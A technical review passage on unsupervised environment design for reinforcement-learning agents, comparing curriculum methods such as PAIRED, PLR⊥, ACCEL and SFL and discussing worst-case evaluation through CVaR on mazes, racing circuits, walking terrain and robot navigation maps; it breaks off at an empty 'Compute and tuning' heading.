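# Testing curriculum-trained agents on the environments where they do worst

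## What curriculum training promises and what a worst-case score measures

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a way of training agents by reinforcement learning in which an algorithm, the teacher, chooses the environments where the agent, the student, practises. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a simulated environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns its observations into actions) to collect more of them. Agents trained this way often fail in environments that differ only slightly from those they practised in, so researchers train them on many variants. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed UED to automate the choice of variants and proved that, under certain conditions, the resulting agent succeeds wherever success is possible. How close real agents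 come to that standard has to be measured, and an average score can hide failures in environments where success is possible.

The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, and each concrete setting of those parameters is a level. The standard example is a maze. In the version that Dennis and colleagues used, walls surround a 13 × 13 grid of 169 free tiles, and a level fixes the agent's starting tile, the goal tile and the positions of up to 50 blocks. That allows more than 10⁴⁰ levels, so nobody can test them all. The agent receives only a 5 × 5 patch of the grid and the direction it is facing, so it has to explore. If it reaches the goal on step M of an episode of at most T steps, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.9·M/T, and otherwise it receives nothing. Because the policy may choose actions partly at random, the agent can reach the goal in one episode and miss it in the next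 on the same maze. Its success rate on a level is the share of episodes in which it reaches the goal.

### How the main methods choose levels

The baseline, domain randomisation (DR), places the start, goal and blocks at random for every episode, regardless of what the agent can already do. Randomly placed blocks seldom line up into walls, so corridors and dead ends are rare under DR.

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the method of Dennis and colleagues, uses a neural network as the teacher. The network places the agent, then the goal, then the blocks one by one. The agent the developer wants to train, called the protagonist, then attempts the maze, as does a second agent called the antagonist. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return, so training pushes the teacher towards mazes that the antagonist solves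 and the protagonist does not.

In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) introduced PLR, a method that sometimes draws a new random level and otherwise replays one the agent has met before. PLR is more likely to replay a level if it has a high score or if the agent has not played it for a long time. The original score is the average size of the agent's errors in predicting its return, a rough proxy for how much the agent could still learn from the level.

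*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced PLR⊥, a robust variant of PLR. PLR⊥ scores levels by an estimate of regret instead of prediction error, and it updates the policy only on replayed levels. The agent still plays new random levels, but only so that the algorithm can score them.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which adds mutation to this scheme. After the agent trains on a replayed maze, ACCEL adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal, runs the agent on the edited maze, and keeps the maze if its estimated regret is high. The mazes start as empty rooms and become more complex over many edits. The method relies on the assumption that a small edit changes regret only a little.

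Sampling for Learnability (SFL), from *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), scores levels by how evenly the agent's successes and failures are mixed, instead of by regret. It runs the current agent on a large batch of random levels, 5,000 by default, and keeps the 1,000 with the most even mix. For the next 50 rounds of training, half of each batch comes from these 1,000 levels and half is random. SFL then selects a new set.

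### Regret and the minimax-regret guarantee

Write $U_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, and $\pi^\star_\theta$ for the best policy on that level. The regret of $\pi$ is what it leaves on the table:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = U_\theta(\pi^\star_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi).$$

A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible:

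$$\pi_{\text{MMR}} \in \arg\min_\pi \max_\theta \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi).$$

A teacher that simply looked for the levels with the lowest return would fail in the maze, because it could surround the goal with blocks. Every policy would then get a return of zero, the lowest possible value, and the agent would have nothing to learn from. A teacher that maximises regret has no incentive to do this, because the best achievable return on a sealed maze is also zero, which makes the regret zero. Regret is also close to zero on a maze that the agent has mastered, so it is high only on mazes that some policy could solve and this agent does not. The time bonus in the reward also steers the teacher towards easier mazes. With a limit of 250 steps, solving a maze in 10 steps gives a return of 0.964, while solving one that needs 200 steps gives 0.28, so a regret-maximising teacher starts with the simplest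 mazes the agent still fails.

Dennis and colleagues trace the competing rules back to decision theory and give small payoff tables in which the rules choose different policies. In one table, a first policy earns 0 on both of two levels, while a second earns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Choosing by worst return selects the first policy, because 0 is higher than −1, even though that policy never succeeds. The first policy's largest regret is 100 and the second's is 1, so minimax regret selects the second. Another table has five levels, and any payoff of 75 or more counts as success. One policy earns 75 on every level. Each of the other policies earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, for an average of 80. Choosing by average return selects a policy that fails on one level, whereas minimax regret selects the policy that always succeeds.

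The theorem behind the promise generalises that table. Suppose that every outcome is either a success or a failure, that rewards within each class differ by less than the gap between the classes, and that a single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then every minimax-regret policy also succeeds on all those levels. The policy assumed to succeed on every solvable level has regret smaller than the gap everywhere, so a minimax-regret policy must also keep its regret below the gap on every level. Failing on a solvable level would give it regret at least as large as the gap.

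That result describes a policy that training still has to find. For PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues show that the protagonist plays a minimax-regret policy if the players have reached a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and if the teacher and the antagonist together form a best response to the protagonist. Matching results for PLR⊥ and ACCEL also assume an equilibrium, and they treat the teacher's score as the true regret. Neither assumption is guaranteed in practice. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that when neural networks represent both the agent and the teacher, the training problem lacks the mathematical structure that the equilibrium argument depends on, and convergence to an equilibrium is unlikely. Computing exact regret requires the best achievable return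 on every level, which is feasible only in simple tasks.

Training on random levels weakens the guarantee further. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* gives a bound for when a regret-maximising teacher supplies a level with probability $q$ and the level is otherwise random. At equilibrium, the agent's largest regret is within $2(B^+ - B^-)(1-q)$ of the best possible, where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest returns. If returns range from 0 to 1 and $q = 1/2$, this margin is 1, the whole range of returns, so the bound excludes nothing. This is the theoretical reason PLR⊥ does not learn from random levels. In practice, however, Monette and colleagues report that methods of this kind tend to work best when the agent also trains on some unfiltered random levels.

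The remaining assumption, that one policy can succeed everywhere, fails when two levels look the same but require different actions. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) use two T-shaped mazes that the agent cannot tell apart, with the goal in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. Choosing the correct arm earns a reward of 1, and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. The agent can only guess, so its expected return is 0 and its regret is 1 on each maze. If ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, a policy that guesses in the T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze still has a maximum regret of 1, so it counts as a minimax regret policy. A teacher at equilibrium would keep choosing T-mazes, even though the agent can no longer improve on them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

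Even the standard maze reward does not meet the theorem's requirement. Rewards for success range from 0.1 to nearly 1, a spread of almost 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. A 60-step detour in an easy maze can therefore add more regret (about 0.22) than complete failure in a maze whose shortest solution takes nearly the whole episode (about 0.1). A reward of 1 for reaching the goal, regardless of speed, and 0 otherwise satisfies the requirement. The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so an agent trained on the standard reward may still succeed everywhere, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

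### What the algorithms compute in place of regret

Since true regret is rarely available, two estimates have become usual. Both use the value function $V$, the agent's running prediction of the return it will still collect. Positive value loss (PVL) starts from the prediction error at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $s_t$ the situation the agent is in (in practice, what it observes) and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. The error is positive when a step turns out better than the agent predicted. PVL adds up the errors from each step $t$ to the end of an episode of length $T$, with a second discount $\lambda$ on the later ones:

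$$A_t = \sum_{j=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^{j}\,\delta_{t+j}.$$

It then counts negative sums as zero and averages over the episode:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max(A_t, 0).$$

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues describe this estimate as highly biased, because it measures the agent against targets that depend on its own current and possibly poor policy. Their alternative, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), takes the highest return that the agent has so far achieved on the level, $R_{\max}$, as the benchmark:

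$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right).$$

This removes the dependence on the current policy, but $R_{\max}$ equals the best possible return only if the agent has played the level perfectly at least once.

Learnability, the score in SFL, needs no value function. Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed choosing the task with the largest $p\,(p^\star - p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate and $p^\star$ the highest success rate that any policy can reach. They derived the rule from simple models of learning. In one of them the expected step towards the target policy is $2\eta\,p\,(1 - p/p^\star)$, with $\eta$ the learning rate, which vanishes both when the agent never succeeds and when it already does as well as possible. If perfect success is achievable, $p^\star = 1$ and the score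 becomes

$$\text{learnability} = p\,(1-p).$$

The score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to about 0.05 when it succeeds 95% of the time. Rutherford and colleagues interpret it as the chance of a success to learn from, multiplied by the room for improvement. It is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. They restrict SFL to deterministic environments with such outcomes. Some restriction is needed because, under the simplified formula, an environment where chance capped every policy's success rate at 50% would keep the maximum score even after the agent had nothing left to learn.

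PVL, MaxMC and learnability can all be zero on a level where true regret is high, which matters for worst-case performance. If an agent has never reached the goal of a solvable maze and correctly predicts that it will earn nothing, all rewards and predictions are zero, so PVL is zero. MaxMC is zero because $R_{\max}$ is zero, and learnability is zero because $p = 0$. True regret is still close to 1 if the maze has a short solution. A curriculum built on any of these scores does not prioritize the maze, so the agent can come to solve it only through skills it learns elsewhere or through a lucky episode when the maze turns up at random. Such mazes are natural candidates for residual failures, the solvable levels on which an agent still fails after training. PVL and MaxMC also have a broader problem in practice. Rutherford and colleagues found that they correlate with success rate and not with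 regret, and *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) lists this result among the known limits of regret-based UED.

### The mean, the minimum and CVaR

An evaluation must summarize an agent's success rates on many levels in a few numbers. Let $p(\theta)$ be the agent's success rate on level $\theta$, and let the evaluator draw levels from some distribution, such as random mazes filtered by a path search to remove those with an unreachable goal. The mean is the expected value of $p(\theta)$ over that distribution. The minimum is the lowest $p(\theta)$ on any solvable level the distribution can produce.

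Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between them. The measure comes from finance, where, as *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) sets out, it is the expected loss within the worst share α of outcomes. With the failure rate as the loss, CVaR at α% becomes the mean success rate over the α% of levels on which the agent does worst:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

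where α is written as a fraction and $F^{-1}(u)$ is the success rate that a share $u$ of the levels do not exceed. For $N$ equally likely levels in order of success rate, from $p_{(1)}$ at the bottom to $p_{(N)}$ at the top, this is the average of the lowest $k = \alpha N$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}.$$

*Risk minimization in life-cycle oil production optimization* (2018) applies the same formula to profits and notes that CVaR is the ordinary mean at α = 100% and the worst case once α is too small to cover more than one outcome. If the cut-off falls inside a group of levels with equal success rates, only enough of the group counts to fill the share α. *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) gives this rule in full.

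Two hypothetical agents illustrate the effect of α. Agent A succeeds in 95% of episodes on every level. Agent B succeeds in every episode on 95% of levels and in none on the other 5%, which might be the mazes with a particular kind of dead end.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (CVaR at 100%) | 95% | 95% |
| CVaR at 50% | 95% | 90% |
| CVaR at 10% | 95% | 50% |
| CVaR at 5% | 95% | 0% |
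| Minimum | 95% | 0% |

The mean does not distinguish them. It can also rank the less robust agent higher. If B's failures covered 4% of levels, its mean would rise to 96% and beat A's, but its CVaR at 5% would be 20%.

Of these scores, the minimum corresponds to the guarantee. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and each level has a policy that always solves it, then regret on a level is $1 - p(\theta)$, and the largest regret is one minus the lowest success rate. The guarantee ignores how common a level is, so a single maze in a billion counts in full. Nobody can compute the minimum over 10⁴⁰ mazes, so the practical substitute is CVaR on a random sample, which is never lower than the true minimum. A low CVaR on solvable levels is therefore evidence against the promised robustness, but a high one doesn't rule out rare failures. If B fails on only one level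 in a thousand, its CVaR at 5% is 98%, better than A's 95%, even though there is a class of mazes B never solves.

CVaR also depends on which levels the evaluator includes. If 5% of the sampled levels are mazes with no path to the goal, every agent scores 0% at α = 5% and the score can't distinguish between them, so a worst-case score needs a stated test of solvability. The evaluator must also estimate each success rate from a handful of episodes, and the number of levels and episodes can raise or lower the score.

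## Average scores on hand-designed levels, 2020 to 2024

The papers that introduced PAIRED, PLR⊥ and ACCEL tested their agents mainly on small sets of levels that people had drawn or selected. The agents did not train on these levels, so researchers call the result zero-shot transfer. In each paper the new method scored highest, but the order of the other methods changed between papers. For example, PAIRED clearly beat domain randomisation in 2020 but lost to it in 2021.

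### Mazes

In 2020 Dennis and colleagues tested agents in six environments. Two differed from the training mazes only in the number of blocks, and a third, Four Rooms, can usually be solved by walking almost straight. The hard ones were 16 Rooms, Labyrinth (a spiral) and Maze (branching corridors with dead ends). For each method they trained five agents from different random seeds and gave each agent ten attempts per environment. PAIRED agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%, which is nine of the 50 attempts the five agents made. Agents trained with the minimax baseline, in which the teacher tries to lower the agent's return, solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and DR agents never solved either.

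A year later Jiang and colleagues kept the three hard mazes and added five more. Three were variants: a rotated Labyrinth, a second 16-room layout and a second branching maze. The other two, PerfectMaze and LargeCorridor, are generators that build a new maze for every attempt. Each score combines 100 attempts per maze across ten training runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the paper's per-maze scores, which are rounded to one decimal, gives this picture:

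| Test mazes | DR | PAIRED | PLR | PLR⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hard mazes from 2020 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Five mazes added in 2021 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| All eight | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The measured gap between PAIRED and DR depended heavily on the choice of test mazes. The two methods scored almost the same on the older mazes, and nearly all of DR's lead came from the new ones. On the original 16-room maze, DR scored 0.9 and PAIRED scored 0.7. On the second 16-room layout, DR scored 0.7 and PAIRED scored 0.0.

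The number of blocks in the training mazes also affected the results. According to Jiang and colleagues, the DR baseline of 2020 placed 25 blocks, while PAIRED's teacher could place up to 50. When they gave both methods 50, PAIRED did worse than DR. After 500 million training steps, DR and all the methods that replay levels solved almost every test maze except Maze and PerfectMaze, where their scores were also similar. Jiang and colleagues judged this setting too easy to separate the methods and based their main comparison on 25 blocks. The lead of PLR⊥ in the table was therefore measured on training mazes where random placement produces little structure, and plain random training did about as well when given more blocks.

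*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* also tested ACCEL on hand-designed mazes, with five training seeds. Its main summary was the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. ACCEL's interquartile mean solved rate was close to perfect, while that of PLR⊥, the next best method, was below 80%. The paper estimated an 80.2% probability that ACCEL improves on PLR⊥. The interquartile mean keeps a few unusual training runs from distorting a comparison, but it is a poor guide to worst-case performance because a method can fail completely in a quarter of its results and still have a perfect score. The paper also plotted the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a target score, which does count the lowest results.

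The same agents were then tested on PerfectMaze, using a 51 × 51 grid, far larger than their training mazes, and more than 5,000 steps per episode. The 2022 paper *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports a success rate of 53% for ACCEL and 25% for PLR⊥, while every other method failed. Exactly one path connects any two open tiles in a perfect maze, so none of the failures were due to an unreachable goal.

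### Racing tracks and walking terrain

To test a task with more frequent rewards than the mazes, Jiang and colleagues recreated 20 Formula One circuits in a driving simulator. The agent steers, accelerates and brakes using an image of the track around the car. It earns points as it covers the track, up to 1,000 in total, and loses 0.1 points per time step. Ten agents per method each attempted every circuit ten times. The researchers compared them with AttentionAgent, an earlier driving agent, using a single set of published weights.

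| Method | Mean over 20 circuits | Average on its worst circuit |
|---|---|---|
| PLR⊥ | 534 | 228 (China) |
| AttentionAgent | 477 | −192 (USA) |
| PLR | 408 | 84 (China) |
| DR | 341 | 115 (China) |
| PAIRED | 19 | −119 (USA) |

PLR⊥ has the highest mean score and the highest score on its worst circuit. AttentionAgent has the second-highest mean and the lowest worst-circuit score, but a single training run is weak evidence about its method. PLR and DR also rank in a different order on the two measures, but the 31-point gap between their worst-circuit scores is no larger than the statistical uncertainty.

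Besides the mean, Jiang and colleagues calculated the lowest return in an agent's ten attempts at each circuit, averaged over the ten agents. PLR⊥ had the highest value on many circuits. This measure shows how badly a drive on a given circuit can go, but the 20 circuits were fixed, so the test did not include a search for circuits on which the agent does badly.

ACCEL's other main test was BipedalWalker, a two-dimensional simulation of a two-legged robot crossing rough ground. In one experiment, *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* trained ten agents per method. It tested them on courses with one type of obstacle each, on the mixed Hardcore course, and on an "extreme" class that combines high stumps, wide pits and rough ground. The methods included ALP-GMM, an older curriculum method that favours terrain on which the agent's returns are changing fastest. Each agent attempted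 the extreme class 1,000 times, with new terrain each time, and every other class 100 times.

| Terrain | PLR⊥ | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Roughness | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Hardcore | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extreme | 1% | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL's average over the six rows is about 45%, but it succeeds in only 12% of attempts on stairs, which were absent from training in this experiment, and 12% on extreme terrain. ALP-GMM nearly matches ACCEL on pits but falls far behind elsewhere, so a test set with more pits would have shown a smaller gap between their averages. The score on extreme terrain is also hard to interpret, because some of the randomly drawn terrain may be impossible for any agent to cross.

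### How tuning and new code changed the order

Researchers usually choose settings, such as how often to replay a level, by checking performance on a few validation levels. Dennis and colleagues used validation levels outside their test set, namely a different maze and labyrinth, a nine-room layout, and mazes with 5 and 40 blocks. Jiang and colleagues chose settings by average return on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze and on the circuits of Italy, Singapore and Germany, and all six names also appear in their test sets. The tuned methods' scores on those levels may therefore be too high. PLR⊥'s lead does not depend on those levels, since it also beat PLR and DR on the five other mazes and had the highest average of the newly trained methods on every circuit. However, three of those five mazes closely resemble the ones used for tuning.

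PAIRED's low rank depended heavily on how researchers trained its teacher. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) identified two faults. In the mazes, the teacher narrowed its designs to a small range before training ended. In the racing task, the teacher found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. Since the teacher's reward is the gap between their scores, it could keep earning reward from simple tracks while the protagonist fell further behind. After 5 million training steps, the protagonist still could not drive plain round tracks.

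Mediratta and colleagues tried several remedies. One gives the teacher and both students a bonus for varying their choices. Another trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist's actions as well as to collect reward, so that it can learn from an agent that already solves the level. A third replaces the learned teacher with ACCEL's random editor but still uses the gap between the two students as the score. They report that the modified versions transferred better than PLR⊥ in the racing task and performed comparably to ACCEL in the mazes. PAIRED's mean of 19 on the circuits therefore reflects one way of optimising the teacher, and is weak evidence about whether regret is a good objective.

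Repeating such comparisons took a lot of computing time. Jiang and colleagues needed about 40 hours on a graphics processor to train one DR agent for 250 million steps in the mazes, and about 160 hours for a PAIRED agent. Their main maze experiments used roughly 18,300 hours in total. The ACCEL paper reused their maze scores for PAIRED and minimax training instead of training those agents again. Those scores therefore came from agents trained for 250 million steps, while the paper's own agents trained for about 350 million.

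Faster software has shortened training. For *minimax*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) rewrote the algorithms and a maze environment in JAX, a library for running numerical code on graphics processors and similar chips, and measured speedups of more than 120 times. *JaxUED* (2024) provides compact versions of the common algorithms, most of them in nearly a single file, and lists training times of 1.0 to 1.7 hours. Researchers can now practically retrain every baseline, including DR, with the same network and the same block budget. But the choice of environments is still narrow. Rutherford and colleagues observe that these libraries work mainly with the relatively small set of environments written in JAX, and that UED studies often use Minigrid, the family of grid worlds that includes the mazes.

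### Why researchers use hand-designed levels

A low score on a hand-designed level often points to a particular missing skill. An agent that handles 16 Rooms but fails Maze probably cannot back out of dead ends, and separate scores for stumps, pits and stairs show which obstacle stops a walking robot. A two-point drop in the average over random mazes does not show which skill is missing. Named levels also let later researchers repeat a test, and researchers noticed the reversal between PAIRED and DR partly because the 2021 study reused the 2020 mazes.

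Hand-designed levels can also matter to people apart from their use as tests, unlike random ones. Engineers designed the Formula One circuits to challenge professional drivers. The circuits also lie outside the training distribution. Training tracks are curves with 12 control points, too few to describe any of the circuits, and a lap of a circuit takes more time steps than a training episode allows. Dennis and colleagues argue that agents will need to handle conditions their developers did not foresee. Random samples from the training generator cannot test for this, however many an evaluator draws.

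### What the average leaves out

With so few levels, an evaluation can easily miss a type of maze that an agent always fails. Suppose that type makes up 5% of all solvable mazes. If an evaluator drew eight mazes at random, the chance of missing it would be 0.95⁸, or about 66%. With 20 mazes it would still be 36%. This calculation doesn't apply to hand-designed sets, because nobody drew their levels at random. The error bars in these papers describe variation between training runs and attempts on the chosen levels. A hundred more attempts on Labyrinth would make the Labyrinth score more precise, but they wouldn't show how the agent performs on mazes outside the set.

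People also tend to choose levels that look difficult to them, which may not be the levels where an agent does worst. Successful PLR⊥ and ACCEL agents approximately follow the maze-solving rule of keeping one hand on the wall. The rule works whenever all the walls connect to the outer boundary, as they do in a perfect maze. An agent that followed it strictly could score 100% on PerfectMaze but fail in a room that a person would find trivial, because it could circle a detached block of wall forever and miss a goal a few tiles away in open space.

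PerfectMaze avoids the problem of small numbers by generating a new maze for every attempt, but each maze then contributes only a single success or failure. ACCEL's 53% on the large version could mean that the agents solve each maze about half the time, or that they always solve 53% of the mazes and never solve the rest. The worst-case success rate would be about 53% in the first case and zero in the second. Telling these apart requires repeated attempts on the same maze.

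### Percentiles in XLand

In 2021, a separate line of work at DeepMind moved away from average scores. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* introduced XLand, a simulated 3D space of generated worlds and multiplayer games, with the aim of training agents that are competent on many tasks and do not fail catastrophically on any. DeepMind measured progress by percentiles of normalised scores on held-out tasks. It used the same percentiles to guide training from one generation of agents to the next, and revised the measure during the project.

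XLand scores need to be normalised because an agent earns reward on every frame in which it satisfies its goal, so the total available differs greatly between tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a later XLand study, divides the agent's total reward on each task by a reference value based on another agent's performance, then usually reports the 20th percentile across tasks. A 20th percentile of 0.5 means that the agent scores at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks. Because the reference agent may not be optimal, scores can exceed 1, and a score of 1 does not mean that regret is zero.

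Excellent results on easy tasks can offset widespread failure on hard ones in a mean, but not in a percentile. However, a percentile doesn't reflect how bad the results below the cut-off are, whereas CVaR at 20% averages those results. Two agents can both have a 20th percentile of 0.5 when one scores 0.45 on each of the worst fifth of tasks and the other scores 0. Their CVaR at 20% would be 0.45 and 0.

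Failures on fewer than 20% of tasks can leave the 20th percentile unchanged. Agent B from the earlier CVaR table never solves its worst 5% of levels, yet its 20th percentile is 100%, higher than agent A's 95%.

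## The 2024 test on each agent's worst sampled levels

In 2024, Rutherford and colleagues replaced the usual handful of test levels with thousands of random ones and averaged each agent's results over the levels where it did worst. They published the test together with their own training method, SFL, which scored higher on it than DR, PLR and ACCEL. In their main experiment, the methods had nearly the same mean over all levels, and the gap appeared only among the hardest ones.

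### The protocol

Rutherford and colleagues consider hand-designed levels arbitrary and a poor test of worst-case robustness. Their replacement has five steps:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels that are solvable, meaning that the goal is reachable.
2. Run the agent for 10 episodes on each level.
3. Pick the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on those levels.
5. Report the average success rate in the new episodes, which is the CVaR at α%.

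They repeat this for every training seed and report the mean and standard error over seeds. At α = 1%, each agent's score is calculated from 100 levels.

The second run is needed because ten episodes give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on every level. It will fail all ten episodes on about one level in 1,024, or roughly ten of the 10,000. Its success rate on those ten levels would be 0% in the original episodes but about 50% in new ones. The new episodes remove this downward bias but leave an upward one, because the selected levels are not exactly the agent's worst.

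### Results in four environments

Rutherford and colleagues built the main environment, JaxNav, to be closer to real robotics than a grid maze. A wheeled robot half a metre wide drives across an 11 × 11 metre map of one-metre cells, up to 60% of which are walls. The robot receives its own speed, the direction of the goal and distance readings from a simulated laser scanner with a range of six metres. It chooses how fast to drive and turn. In the multi-agent version, four robots share a map and each has its own goal.

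The other two environments, Minigrid mazes and XLand-Minigrid, came from earlier work. The mazes in this test have up to 60 walls. In XLand-Minigrid, each task combines a goal with a set of rules for how objects interact, and the agent has to adapt to rules it has not seen before. The tasks come from a database of three million, so ACCEL, which works by editing levels, does not apply.

| Environment | Seeds | Randomly sampled levels | Other test levels |
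|---|---|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | 10 | Methods similar at α = 100%; SFL ahead in the tail | SFL ahead on hand-designed maps |
| JaxNav, four robots | 5 | SFL ahead | SFL ahead on hand-designed maps |
| Minigrid | 10 | SFL ahead in the tail | Most methods similar on hand-designed mazes |
| XLand-Minigrid | 5 | SFL ahead of DR and PLR | SFL ahead in mean return on an evaluation set |

Rutherford and colleagues published these scores as curves, without a table of values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. A large gap on the worst levels can have little effect on the mean. If one agent succeeds 60% of the time on its worst 1% of levels and another succeeds 10%, and they perform equally well on the rest, their means differ by half a percentage point.

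Minigrid allows the most direct comparison with the older way of testing, because its hand-designed mazes are the usual ones from earlier UED studies. Most methods scored about the same on those mazes. The same agents' scores differed on the worst random mazes, so testing only on the hand-designed mazes would have missed the difference.

For four robots, Rutherford and colleagues also tracked success on 100 random maps during training. This is enough to estimate average performance, but the worst 5% is only five maps, too few for a reliable worst-case estimate. *TRACED* (2025), a paper on a later training method of the same name, repeated the four-robot evaluation with three seeds, using CVaR and the original settings. TRACED beat PLR⊥ at every value of α and performed about as well as SFL, which supports SFL's lead over PLR⊥ in this environment.

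### The oracle

In single-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues also trained agents with a method they call Perfect Regret. It follows the same procedure as SFL but scores each level by the agent's failure rate, $1-p$. This score is close to true regret but not identical, because JaxNav also rewards speed and penalises collisions. The method is an oracle because it draws only solvable levels, and a normal training run does not know in advance which levels are solvable. When Rutherford and colleagues removed the solvability filter, the method did badly because it filled its training set with impossible maps.

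Only the oracle matched SFL on both the worst sampled levels and the hand-designed maps. This suggests that the older methods did worse because of the estimates they use in place of regret, rather than because regret is a poor objective. However, the comparison favors the oracle, since PLR and ACCEL had to train without a solvability filter.

One weakness of SFL is that it ignores solvable levels that the agent never solves. The oracle gives those levels the highest possible score. If they had been an important part of the tail, the oracle should have done clearly better than SFL there. It didn't, which suggests that on these maps SFL agents learned most of the missing skills from levels they could already solve some of the time.

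### Why the regret estimates chose unhelpful levels

To find out what the estimates measure, Rutherford and colleagues took the best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC and collected 2,500 JaxNav levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They ran the agent on each level again and compared the MaxMC and PVL scores with its success rate. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and only a slight correlation with success rate, so it is fairer to call it mostly noise than a measure of success. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but its values varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones.

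Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's value predictions are the cause, because a robot that can't see most of the map can't predict its return well. Poor predictions can reverse the ranking. Suppose an easy map and a hard map look the same at the start, and the agent always solves the easy one (return 1) and never solves the hard one (return 0). If the two are equally common, its best prediction at the start is 0.5 on both. The first term of MaxMC, $R_{\max} - V$, is then $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ on the easy map and $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$ on the hard one. The easy map gets the higher score, although its regret is zero.

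The levels that the methods stored for training fit this account. Rutherford and colleagues averaged the contents of each method's buffer, its store of levels, over training and over three seeds:

| Set of levels | Mean learnability | Mean success | Median success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
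| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Random levels drawn by SFL | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Levels selected by SFL | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The agent could already solve most levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers. The random levels also had a mean learnability of only 0.01, so by this measure the levels PLR and ACCEL selected were hardly better than random ones. That would explain why they had trouble beating DR.

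For PLR with MaxMC, the mean failure rate over buffer levels is 0.16 and the mean of $p(1-p)$ is 0.02. Dividing the second by the first gives about 0.13, which is the average success rate when each level is weighted by its failure rate. The failures therefore came mainly from levels the agent almost never solved, some of which may have been impossible, and few levels had intermediate success rates.

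Useful levels are rare in random samples too, so SFL has to search for them. With a mean learnability of 0.01, at most 4% of levels can have the maximum score of 0.25. In JaxNav, SFL drew 5,000 levels at a time, kept the 100 with the highest learnability, and trained only on those. The maps it selected had slightly fewer walls and slightly longer shortest routes than PLR's. Rutherford and colleagues looked at the learnable maps and found that they involved a lot of turning and tight manoeuvring around obstacles, which wall counts and path lengths don't measure.

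They then swapped parts between the methods to see which mattered. The older methods did better when they scored levels by learnability instead of MaxMC, which fits the diagnosis. But SFL with learnability beat every other combination, so its periodic search through new random levels seems to help too.

Another set of experiments changed the formula for learnability. In one version, every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 had the same score. This filter did worse than normal SFL but beat all the UED baselines in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of SFL's advantage therefore comes from skipping levels where the agent always succeeds or always fails. In JaxNav, moving the peak of the score from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 gave the best result, while a peak at 0.99 performed poorly. Another version approximated true regret with a score that rises as the success rate falls but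 is zero for levels the agent never solves. It matched learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2025) also conclude, in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. Three of these four researchers worked on the 2024 study, so their conclusion is not independent confirmation.

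### Compute and tuning

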